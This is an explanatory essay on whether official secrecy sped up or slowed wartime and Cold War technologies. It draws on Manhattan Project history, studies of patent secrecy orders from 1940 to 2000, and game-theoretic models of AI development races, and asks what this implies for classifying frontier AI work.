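# Did classification speed up or slow down wartime and Cold War technologies, and what does that imply for secret AI projects?

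## Classification and the four questions it raises

When a government classifies information, it legally restricts access to people it has approved, for reasons of national security. During the Second World War and the Cold War, governments classified much of the research behind radar, codebreaking, early computers, nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft. Some of those projects finished remarkably fast, and people who worked on them have disagreed since 1945 about whether the secrecy helped. The disagreement matters now because some policy researchers suggest that governments classify work on frontier AI, the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers the American law on nuclear secrets as a ready precedent.

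### Kinds of official secrecy

Most American classification rests on an executive order, a directive that a president issues without a vote in Congress. The current one is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Congressional Research Service (2025) still treated as the governing text in December 2025. An authorized official may classify information that the government owns or controls if the official reasonably expects its disclosure to harm national security and can describe the harm. There are three levels: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. In the 1930s, radar may have been the first large scientific effort that the American armed services classified, according to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter by Arvin Quist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Energy Department's classifiers.

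To see classified information, a person needs both a security clearance and a need-to-know, which is an official finding that they require that particular information for a government task. At Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, scientists with white badges could attend director J. Robert Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's problems. Workers with red or blue badges learned only what their jobs required (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Security and Secrecy*, 2014).

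Compartmentalization applies the same test to how a whole project is organized. Managers divide the work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, split up its plant blueprints and spread its raw material orders among many suppliers so that no single contractor could work out the project's purpose.

Officials protect some secrets with special access programs, which limit access more strictly than the secrecy level alone requires. Under the 2009 order, a handful of senior officials may create one, and only if the threat to the information is exceptional and the number of people with access will stay reasonably small. The best-known examples are the American programs that produced the first stealth aircraft.

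The government can also impose secrecy on people who have never worked for it, such as a firm seeking a patent on a new sonar. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can issue a secrecy order if officials decide that disclosing an invention would harm national security (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not disclose the invention until the order ends. Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in 2020.

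Restricted Data is the American legal category for nuclear weapons information. Unlike ordinary classified information, it doesn't need an official to classify it. Information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists ("born secret", or "born classified"), whoever thought of it. In 2001, for instance, the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately developed information on separating isotopes with lasers was Restricted Data. In principle, someone without a clearance could write down an idea that is Restricted Data and not be allowed to keep the paper.

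### How the American system grew

Before 1940 the United States restricted almost no science, and university scientists published what they liked. The Army began restricting access to information about its fortifications in 1869, according to the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information. The armed services also kept some of their own research secret.

Physicists were the first to give this up. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin split the uranium nucleus with neutrons. Within months other groups had measured that each split released two or more further neutrons, which made a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, look possible. Another chapter by Quist, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, describes what followed. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in America, Britain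 and France to hold back their results. The attempt failed that year, partly because of poor communication with the French group. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. By June the physicist Gregory Breit was running a committee that reviewed papers on fission before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and promised to print them later under their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit.

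The same month, President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee, a body of civilian scientists under the engineer Vannevar Bush. It became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development a year later. The committee's leaders had to persuade the military that professors could keep secrets, so they took oaths, made chief investigators sign secrecy pledges and adopted compartmentalization. They did this two years before the Army took over the bomb project and General Leslie Groves made compartmentalization stricter. The committee's secretary later wrote that such strict compartmentalization had been unnecessary, though he thought it had probably made the services more willing to share their secrets early on.

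Formal law lagged behind practice. Roosevelt issued the first presidential classification order in March 1940, relying on a 1938 statute about military installations and equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* finds no sign that Congress had expected the statute to support such a system.

Wartime classification became a permanent peacetime system. The first draft of what became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. But a witness warned senators that the two ran into each other "in indescribable confusion", and news of Soviet espionage in Canada and the United States arrived while they were deliberating. The final Act restricted nearly everything and created a category called Restricted Data. Under it, the new Atomic Energy Commission got *Scientific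 American* in 1950 to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroy 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1951 President Truman extended the power to classify to non-military agencies, and Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act. Quist thinks many scientists accepted peacetime classification because the war had accustomed them to it. Congress loosened the nuclear rules in 1954, when industry wanted to build reactors, and let the Commission release whatever it judged to carry no "undue risk".

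Britain and the Soviet Union handled secrecy differently from the United States. Britain relied on the Official Secrets Act, a general criminal law against disclosing official information. The United States has no such act, and *What Level of Damage to National Security* (2021), an anonymous overview, lists the separate laws it uses instead, including the Espionage Act of 1917 and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Soviet Union isolated its scientific institutes from one another. A 1987 American panel, quoted by Quist, blamed this isolation for duplicated effort "despite central planning", slow diffusion of new ideas and errors that better peer review would have caught. The panel was studying American controls on technology and judged the Soviet system from outside.

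### Four questions in one

"Did secrecy speed up or slow down the technology?" runs together four questions.

1. Speed inside the program: did the approved team get its result sooner or later than the same team would have in the open?
2. Spread at home: how much longer did other firms, laboratories and agencies in the same country wait before they could use the results and build on them?
3. Speed of rivals: how much did secrecy delay other countries' programs, if it delayed them at all?
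4. Safety knowledge: did secrecy change what people knew about how the technology could fail or cause harm, and about how to prevent it?

A country's lead, meaning how far its program is ahead of its nearest rival's, depends on the speed of both programs. A secrecy rule that delays the program by six months and its rival by a year widens the lead, and the reverse narrows it. People who agreed that secrecy had drawbacks could still disagree about its effect on the lead. According to a 1946 report on American wartime science, enemy scientists had so often found the same techniques independently that secrecy mostly slowed American production and shrank the American advantage. After a conference with Soviet scientists in 1955, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner worried instead that staying ahead would be very hard if the other side learned everything the Americans knew and withheld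 its own findings.

Uranium research in 1940 and 1941 shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. One paper that the Americans withheld reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, so graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. German scientists measured the same quantity incorrectly and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Withholding the paper probably hurt the German program, and it did little harm to the American one because American researchers in the field still saw the withheld results. But Breit was also secretive about research on fast neutrons, the kind that matters in a bomb, and Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, failed to pass on an early draft of the 1941 British report that a bomb was feasible. Quist judges that the two men's secretiveness probably delayed the American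 bomb significantly. Withholding papers also revealed information, because the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission and inferred that there was a secret program.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

When a secret project finishes quickly, secrecy is rarely the only unusual thing about it. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, and in 1943 the government's uranium program had priority over every other purchase of minerals. The project employed most of the leading nuclear physicists and chemists of the United States, Britain and Canada, along with émigrés from Germany, Austria and Italy. Quist himself cites this concentration of talent to explain how such a compartmentalized project could do so well. Congressional leaders also agreed to secret budgets without legislative oversight. Any of these factors might account for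 the project's speed. Because they occurred alongside secrecy, the outcome alone isn't enough to separate their effects, a problem called confounding.

Exemption from ordinary rules is hard to separate from secrecy, because secrecy may have been the means of getting it. General Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, recalled telling the Secretary of the Air Force in 1950 that nobody could set up another Manhattan Project in peacetime, when it would be impossible to impose the degree of secrecy "essential to avoid interference". If Nichols was right, secrecy did produce part of the speed, because it left fewer people with the power to object. A government that wanted the speed could try to grant the exemption openly, but it would also have to consider what problems the objectors might have caught.

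Selection also complicates comparisons between secret and open projects. Governments classify work that looks urgent, promising or dangerous, so secret projects usually differed from open ones even before they were classified.

Secret projects that fail may never become known, because they may leave only a few boxes in a closed archive, while successful ones end in a weapon, a battle or a book. Some failures do surface. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy chose a gun-control system for its warships in secret. Quist, following the historian William McNeill, blames the secrecy for the choice of an inferior system, which hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland. But it took a battle to test that system, and a secret program that officials cancel before anyone uses the product never gets such a test.

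Historians depend on the records that officials have released. Agencies have to choose which old documents to open because line-by-line review is expensive. In 1996 it cost some agencies a dollar or more a page. Their choices can look odd to outsiders. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists seventeen interview transcripts from the 9/11 Commission that remain classified more than two decades later, against the commission's stated wishes.

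Witnesses also had a stake in the question. In *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein lists eight stock stories about the project's secrecy and traces some of them to the people who first pushed them. The government promoted the "best-kept secret" story as deliberate public relations. In late 1945, while Congress was deciding who would control atomic energy, Szilard and his allies promoted the view that secrecy had slowed them down. Szilard told senators that without compartmentalization America would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Groves said in 1954 that scientists who saw the whole project would have frittered their time away on whatever interested them. Because Groves defended compartmentalization, his 1946 testimony deserves more weight. He conceded then that restricting what scientists knew had perhaps kept some of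 them from their best work, though he held that military security came first.

Accounts of the same event can conflict. The chemist Harold Urey testified in 1945 that staff at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge learned of the danger of an accidental chain reaction only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. J. M. Googin told Quist in 1988 that the staff had already known, and that later measurements showed that the original equipment had been safe.

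Each kind of evidence avoids some of these problems, but none avoids them all. An economist who builds a model has to specify how secrecy acts, for instance by causing duplicated work or delaying imitation. The economist can then derive the conditions under which a lead grows, but needs other evidence to estimate the sizes of the effects. Statistical studies of secret patents come closest to an experiment. The patent office put secrecy orders on thousands of inventions and left similar ones alone, so researchers can compare how much follow-on invention each group led to, often by counting patent citations. This removes much of the confounding if the two groups were alike. Outsiders cannot check that for modern orders because the government has not released its criteria (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). Patents also provide far more evidence about how inventions spread at home than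 about rivals or accidents.

Project histories show the sequence of events, which the statistics lack. A historian with dated documents can show that one group lacked a fact that another group had, and how many months passed before the first group learned it. Historians can only guess what would have happened otherwise, but they can guess better when the same technology was developed secretly in one place and openly in another. Accident records provide similar evidence about safety knowledge. An investigator can ask whether someone else in the program already knew of the hazard, but has no evidence from near misses that nobody wrote down.

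Spy cases and opened foreign archives provide the most direct evidence about rivals. They show how long a secret held, but not how fast a rival would have moved without the stolen papers. Members of official reviews, such as the Defense Science Board's 1970 study of secrecy, could read classified files that outside scholars could not. They have also tended to have long careers in or near secret work, so their criticism of secrecy is stronger evidence than their praise.

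## How secrecy could speed up or slow down a technology in theory

Secrecy limits who knows about a piece of work. It is easier to explain how this can slow the work down than how it can speed the work up.

### Ways to lose time

People who can't see each other's results repeat each other's experiments, including the failed ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists this duplication among the drawbacks of trade secrecy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Some repetition is useful as a check, so the loss is smaller than the number of repeated experiments suggests.

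Secrecy also keeps apart ideas that only work together. Bostrom sketches a model of this in a note and calls it "too simple to be realistic". Each researcher comes across key ideas at random, and an invention needs a certain number of them. Suppose it needs three, and each of ten researchers has a 10% chance of finding any given idea within a year. If they work in isolation, the chance that one of them finds all three is about 1%. If they pool what they find, it is about 28%. If the invention needs only one idea, isolation makes no difference, because the chance that someone finds it is about 65% either way. A compartmentalized project can avoid much of the loss if someone senior sees the work in every compartment and recognizes what fits together, though it then depends on that person's time and judgment.

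Errors last longer when fewer people can spot them. Bostrom suspects that this harms safety more than performance. Engineers who overestimate how well a machine works will usually find out when it runs badly, but they may get no feedback for years if they are wrong about a rare accident. Outside critics are therefore more useful for catching safety errors.

Finally, secrecy shrinks the pool of people available to work on a technology, because some can't get a clearance and others don't want one. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and Bostrom thinks this matters most to capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their ability. In wartime a government can appeal to patriotism instead, so secrecy probably deters more researchers in peacetime.

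### Ways to gain time, or to cost a rival time

Secrecy can shield a project from interference, as General Nichols argued about the Manhattan Project. Bostrom similarly argues that if AI companies are open about what their systems can do, a government can see when and where to step in.

Secrecy can also encourage investment, because a firm that expects competitors to copy its results for free has less reason to pay for research. This argument goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. It is why Bostrom can't say whether a general rule of openness would speed up AI or slow it down, although he thinks a single developer becoming more open would probably speed it up. The argument is weaker for a bomb or a stealth aircraft, where the government pays for the research.

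Denying results to rivals forces them to discover for themselves what they could otherwise have read or stolen, but it does not speed up the home program.

### A worked example

A small formula shows how these effects trade off. Suppose the home country makes progress h per year and its rival would make progress r on its own. The home country then pulls ahead by h − r each year, but a share L of that advantage leaks to the rival. After T years,

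lead = T(1 − L)(h − r).

The numbers below are invented. One unit is what the home program achieves in a year of open work, and T is five years.

| Case | h | r | L | Home progress | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Secret, 20% slower | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.05 |
| Secret, 40% slower | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Open, stronger rival | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
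| Secret, 20% slower, stronger rival | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4 | 0 |

In the second case, secrecy cuts the home program's output from five units to four and the rival's from 4.5 to 2.95, so the home program's lead roughly doubles, from 0.5 to 1.05. Both countries have worse technology than they would have had in the open, so the policy is a failure if judged only by speed.

A slowdown cuts the lead by a larger percentage than it cuts h. A 20% cut in h reduces the yearly advantage from 0.5 to 0.3, a 40% cut. Once the slowdown passes about 36%, the secret program's lead is smaller than the open program's. Against the stronger rival, that threshold is about 14%, and a 20% slowdown removes the lead entirely. Secrecy also has to reduce leakage enough. If leakage falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, a 20% slowdown leaves a lead of 0.45, slightly smaller than the open program's. The formula therefore favors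 secrecy for a country that is far ahead and can keep its secrets.

The model leaves out several effects. It uses constant rates, but an early delay in a field may compound as later work builds on earlier work. It also has leaks flowing in only one direction, so a secretive country in the model loses nothing by having less to trade for its allies' results. A rival might get a stolen design all at once rather than at a steady rate. Finally, r doesn't depend on what the rival believes, but a rival that notices a secret program may start its own, as the Soviet Union did after Flerov saw that American journals had gone quiet.

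Another problem with the formula is that a bigger lead may not be better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, and find that a wider gap between very hostile competitors can increase risk. A leader might even benefit from giving up some of its lead. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Stafford and Trager, the leader shares some discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous one.

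### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

Classification hides both a program's technical results and its progress. Several models deal only with hidden progress and how it affects the care competitors take.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build the first very powerful AI, though they think the model fits any race with a large advantage for whoever finishes first. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success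 as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

They look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone, under three assumptions about who knows what:

- Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance at s = μ/(en).
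- Each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the risks.
- Everyone knows everything. The leader sets its safety to its gap over the second team divided by e, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting corners to catch up.

In every case, s can't exceed 1. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero with no knowledge, 33% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge here because even two strong teams cut corners if they are closely matched, whereas with private knowledge a weak team can win only if the other team is weak too. Private knowledge can be the riskier of the two when enmity is low and skill matters little. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge.

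A government can't keep its scientists from knowing how good they are, so a classified program is closest to the private case. The relevant comparison is therefore 33% against 42%, which is a much weaker argument for secrecy than the figure of zero. Armstrong and colleagues also concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) keep most of this setup but drop the assumption that the best score always wins. They add a number m, for decisiveness, that sets how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state ahead by 0.1 wins about 73% of the time if m is 10, but about 52% if m is 1. As m grows without limit, their model approaches the earlier one.

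This one change can reverse the result. In their main example (two states, enmity 0.9 and μ = 1.44), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, when capabilities are public, closely matched states gain too little from a small edge to risk a disaster, and states that know they are far behind don't compete. With private knowledge, a weak state can't tell how far behind it is and keeps cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's life, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. If so, revealing capabilities would be safer than hiding them at first, but riskier later.

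They illustrate this with four cases. The United States learned from the 1957 launch of the satellite Sputnik that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and sped up its own work. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons program and did not set off a race. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons can see how far behind they are, and stay out of the race. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their missile force without offering proof, and the Americans, who thought they were losing, built missiles quickly.

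The missile case is weaker than it looks, because most of the American build-up came after the Americans had discovered their mistake. By 1961 they knew that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4, yet the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. The four cases also measure how hard states competed, and provide little evidence about how likely a disaster was.

There is a little evidence from people playing such a race in an experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind chose unsafe development more often. This fits the idea that position in a race affects caution, but it fits less well with the hope that laggards who know their position will give up, unless the participants were close enough to think they could still win.

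### Would a leader use its lead to be careful?

Bostrom worries that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, the leading developers will be closer together, and a leader with rivals close behind can't pause without being overtaken. Suppose that making an AI system controllable takes six months of work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would have to let someone else go first, perhaps someone less careful. A developer with a small lead would face the same problem with a safety measure that made its system run a hundred times slower.

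Bostrom favors openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, and has mixed views on openness about capabilities. He also thinks early openness about code and science may do little harm, because the results will have spread anyway by the time the race gets dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. In this model, three AI labs share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. They rush through the most dangerous period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. If every lab had to publish its findings immediately, they would also take 69 months without the rule, because no lab could get ahead by hurrying and each would bear all the extra danger it created. These figures come from illustrative inputs, so the direction of the result matters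 more than its size.

Bostrom and Gan disagree about the effect of a lead. Bostrom argues that a lead gives a careful developer time to work on safety, and that among many close competitors there is likely to be one who would go ahead regardless. In Gan's model, the labs are alike, none is careless, and they rush because they hope to gain a lead. Gan notes that in practice labs delay publication and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals read what they publish. These limits matter more than the model's result when the rivals are hostile governments, which wouldn't publish in return.

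In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, each side chooses only once, so neither can watch its rival and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a constant fraction g of the firms' top speed. If each firm's progress stays hidden for a time L (here a delay, not leakage), a firm that breaks an informal truce can build up a lead of L(1 − g) before the other notices. With a six-month delay and g at one half, the lead is three months of full-speed work. A longer delay makes the truce harder to keep, so secrecy that looks mildly protective when each side chooses once can undermine the restraint that repeated contact makes possible.

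Openness doesn't always help here either. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, finds that when firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection has to become faster still before both will stop.

A rival can infer from a safety warning that whoever issued it has got far enough to discover the danger, and may speed up in response. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) shows that advanced labs will keep quiet more often because they have the most to lose if a rival speeds up. So the programs that know the most may find it hardest to follow Bostrom's advice to be open about safety. Still, if a lab's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, the warnings it chooses to give reduce that risk on balance.

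### Predictions that history can test

Historians can't observe L, m or enmity directly, but the arguments above imply different things about what they should find.

- Compartments should cost the most time in projects that needed several ideas from different specialties, and less where someone could see across all of them. If a project sped up after its managers relaxed the rules, that would be good evidence.
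- Withholding a result should slow follow-on invention more when many outsiders could have used it.
- Secrecy should widen a lead when the rival depends on copying. It should narrow the lead when the rival is nearly as fast and finds the same things independently.
- Mistakes about safety should survive longer in secret programs than mistakes about performance.
- Secrecy late in a technology's development should do more good than secrecy early on. The graphite measurement that the Americans withheld in 1940 already counts against this, since it came very early and probably hurt the German program badly.
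- States that overestimate a hidden rival should hurry, and should ease off when they learn the truth. The American missile build-up fits only the first half.
- If a secret lead buys caution, leaders who had one should sometimes have slowed down to deal with a danger. The Manhattan Project is an awkward case, because Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that it went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

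## Patents kept secret by order, 1940 to 2000

In July 1940 Congress let the patent office order inventions kept secret for as long as it thought the national interest required. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, on roughly one in every 25 applications. It lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945. Because of that mass release, researchers can estimate how much less other people built on inventions that stayed secret longer.

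### The wartime orders

A patent examiner who thought an application bore on national defense sent it to reviewers from four agencies. If any one of them recommended secrecy, the Patent Office issued an order. The inventor got a standard letter and had no right of appeal. From 1941, disclosing the invention risked two years in prison. The inventor could offer it to the government and hope for payment later. An order could also endanger patent rights abroad. National Cash Register stood to lose its British rights to an invention unless it pursued an application there, which its American secrecy order forbade.

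Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives. At the peak, more than half of a year's applications in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber were made secret. By 1979 the patent office had granted 6,353 of the 8,475, and later patents cited these over one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. The extra citations probably reflect which inventions were chosen for secrecy, rather than any benefit from secrecy itself. One reviewer said he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether it could help the enemy, and inventions that pass that test tend to be important.

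Patent examiners, rather than inventors, added most citations in this period while checking whether an application was new. A citation therefore shows only that two inventions are closely related, and the later inventor may never have read the cited patent. Citations still give a reasonable count of follow-on inventions.

### Comparing long secrecy with short

Gross avoided the selection problem by comparing inventions with different filing dates. An invention filed in the autumn of 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in the spring of 1945 stayed secret for a few months. If the reviewers applied the same standard throughout, the two inventions should be comparable and differ mainly in how long they were hidden. For applications filed in 1940, the orders added about 2.5 years to the wait for a patent, doubling it. They added 1.3 years for 1942 applications and had no detectable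 effect by 1944.

For each filing year, the table gives Gross's estimate of how many percentage points more or less likely a secret patent was to receive at least one later citation than a patent that reviewers had considered and left open. "Contractors" had research contracts with the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, and "outsiders" did not.

| Year filed | Outsiders' patents | Contractors' patents |
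|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from July) | −6.5 | +4.8 |
| 1941 | −3.9 | −0.2 |
| 1942 | −1.7 | +3.2 |
| 1943 | +2.1 | +0.8 |
| 1944 | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| 1945 (to June) | +6.4 | +3.2 |

Among outsiders, the gap moves by about 13 percentage points between 1940 and 1945. About 86% of all patents received at least one citation, so Gross describes the 1945 patents as nearly 15% more likely to be cited. They also received about 1.65 times as many citations in total (an appendix table gives 1.77). The effect is mainly on whether a patent got a first or second citation. Gross found no detectable effect on whether a patent got four or more, so the evidence that secrecy held back the most influential inventions is weak.

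Reviewers approved secrecy for about 40% of the applications they saw in 1945, up from 25% in 1941, so they don't seem to have become choosier. If they had, the 1945 patents would look better for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The approval rate could also have risen because examiners stopped sending them weak candidates, but then the patents that reviewers left open should have improved too, and they show no such trend. Secrecy also had no detectable effect on how often firms' later patents cited their earlier ones. This fits the idea that missing information caused the loss, because a firm always knew about its own inventions.

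Orders that ended in 1945 reduced citations counted up to 1979 because the citations lost while the patents were secret were never made up. Gross found that most of the shortfall was in patents filed three or four years after the original, and that it faded after that. For an invention filed in 1940, those years are 1943 and 1944, when it was still secret. Once inventors could see the secret work, they used it at about the normal rate. Gross calls the shortfall a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions. New technical words in patent titles show a similar pattern, although that test covered only 561 words.

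### Why the contractors' patents did not suffer

The contractors' column in the table shows no upward trend. The change from 1940 to 1945 is −1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +6, so a loss as large as the outsiders' is unlikely. This matters because contractors filed between 60% and 80% of the secret patents in most war years. Gross finds no detectable effect when pooling contractors and outsiders. Only firms outside the official research effort show a clear loss.

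The contractors may have escaped this effect because they could get permission to share their inventions. Letters from 1943 show that they could ask to disclose a secret invention, especially to military suppliers. If this explanation is right, the people best placed to build on a contractor's invention may have heard about it anyway, while an outsider's invention stayed secret.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A 1942 memorandum describes how an applicant could petition to tell "reliable and responsible persons" about an invention in order to develop or manufacture it, and the quoted passage doesn't limit this to contractors. Contractors may just have found permission easier to get, since they already dealt with the officials who decided. Gross doesn't count how many permissions anyone received.

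Another possible explanation is the contractors' size. Only 306 of the nearly 135,000 patent owners in the 1940s were contractors, and they included Bell Labs, General Electric and Westinghouse. Competitors watch big laboratories, and engineers move between them, so news of the contractors' work may have spread without formal permission. The sharing explanation would look much stronger if most citations of the contractors' secret patents came from other contractors. Gross doesn't report this breakdown, but a later study of secrecy orders has a relevant result.

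### Firms, catalogues and new words

The orders also reduced some firms' patenting after the war. Gross studied firms that had patented in a field before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order in it. Relative to before the war, outsiders whose wartime applications in the field had all been made secret were about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in it in 1946–50 than outsiders with almost none made secret. The gap was still 26 points in 1956–60. Gross again found no detectable effect for contractors. The effect was largest for firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents.

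These firms might have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts this, because large firms should find it easiest to switch from patents to trade secrets, and the firms that left were small. Some firms may also have left because military demand collapsed in 1945. They had all patented in the field before the war, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 may have helped keep them away by making the threat of secrecy orders permanent.

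To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched five editions of the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogue for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war, 45 of them from secret patents. The 1944 edition contained none of those 45 but 50 of the other 527. The 1946 edition contained one of the 45, and the 1955–56 edition contained six, or 13%, compared with 15% of the others. This looks like a delay of a few years rather than a permanent loss. But the numbers are very small, and the result weakened when Gross allowed for one-letter scanning errors. Most of the missing terms came from other companies' patents, so the test is weak evidence of whether Du Pont held back its own inventions.

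The orders seem to have kept inventions out of print. Gross tracked 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, both in the text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than other new words. Then their use jumped and stayed high. Words from patents that reviewers had considered but decided not to make secret show no such jump.

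It is unclear whether this protected anything from the enemy. One of Gross's example words is "fission", which physicists in every major country had known about since 1939, and spies could learn about inventions before they appeared in books. The government was also relaxing ordinary wartime classification in 1945, so the secrecy orders can't explain the whole effect.

### Secrecy orders from 1982 to 2000

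Wartime is an unusual setting for a study of invention. By 1943 patent applications had fallen by nearly half as the country moved its resources into the war. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) therefore examines 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that were under secrecy orders for a time. It compares secrecy with ordinary publication, whereas Gross compares long secrecy with short secrecy.

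Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so researchers had to look instead at the earlier patents that each secret invention built on. If secrecy keeps people from building on an invention, fewer people will work on that line of research, and the earlier patents should also get fewer new citations.

An invented example shows how the matching works. Suppose a firm applies in 1985 to patent an improved antenna, and the patent office keeps the application secret until 1990. The application cites an older antenna patent, A, which was filed in 1978 and has four citations by 1985. The researchers first find an ordinary patent from 1985 in the same field as the secret one. From the older patents it cites, they pick one, B, that is also an antenna patent from 1978 with exactly four citations by 1985. Up to that point, A and B look equally promising. If B gains four more citations by 1990 and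 A gains only two, the researchers attribute the difference to the secrecy order.

These strict rules discard most of the data. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also dropped secrecy orders that lasted three years or less from their main estimate, because an ordinary patent took about two years to appear anyway. That left 505 older patents like A and 1,244 like B. The 505 were connected to only 297 of the original 2,542 secret patents.

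While the orders were in force, the older patents behind secret inventions received 1.35 fewer citations than matched patents, a loss equal to 41% of the sample average. A statistical method better suited to small counts gives a loss of 29%, and stricter matching gives 50%. The number of later patents with similar text, a measure that doesn't depend on examiners' choices, also fell by about a quarter. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, but it is substantial by every method.

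The best check uses secrecy orders that lasted less than a year. These should have had no effect, since the patent office would not have published the applications any sooner without them, and De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no detectable effect. If the types of invention that attract secrecy orders were simply in declining fields, a loss should have appeared under the short orders too.

The citation gap persisted after secrecy orders were lifted. In the five years after publication, the older patents behind secret inventions gained an average of 1.3 further citations, against 2.5 for their matches. De Rassenfosse attributes this to research having taken a different path by then, according to a notice from his Swiss university, EPFL's *New study on the impact of patent disclosure on follow-on inventions* (2024). This loss lasted longer than the one Gross found, where citations soon returned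 to a normal rate. The results may differ because Gross tracks citations to the secret inventions themselves, which were new to readers when published, while the later study tracks citations to the older patents behind them.

Some of the loss is probably due to follow-on inventions that were hidden too, but it would be surprising if most of it were. A firm working close to a secret invention might get its own order, or avoid the patent office for fear of one. But when De Rassenfosse and colleagues excluded citations from every firm that had ever received a secrecy order, the results were similar. Citations also fell by about 38% of the average in fields where the patent office had issued no orders.

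They also split the citations by whether the citing firm had done research for the Defense Department, which bears on the puzzle about contractors. Citations from defense contractors fell by about 27% of their average, and citations from everyone else fell by about 72%. This fits the idea that people inside the defense world hear about secret work through other channels. It doesn't quite address Gross's result, because it concerns who used the knowledge rather than who owned the secret patent. The 27% drop also shows that defense contractors lost something despite any such channels.

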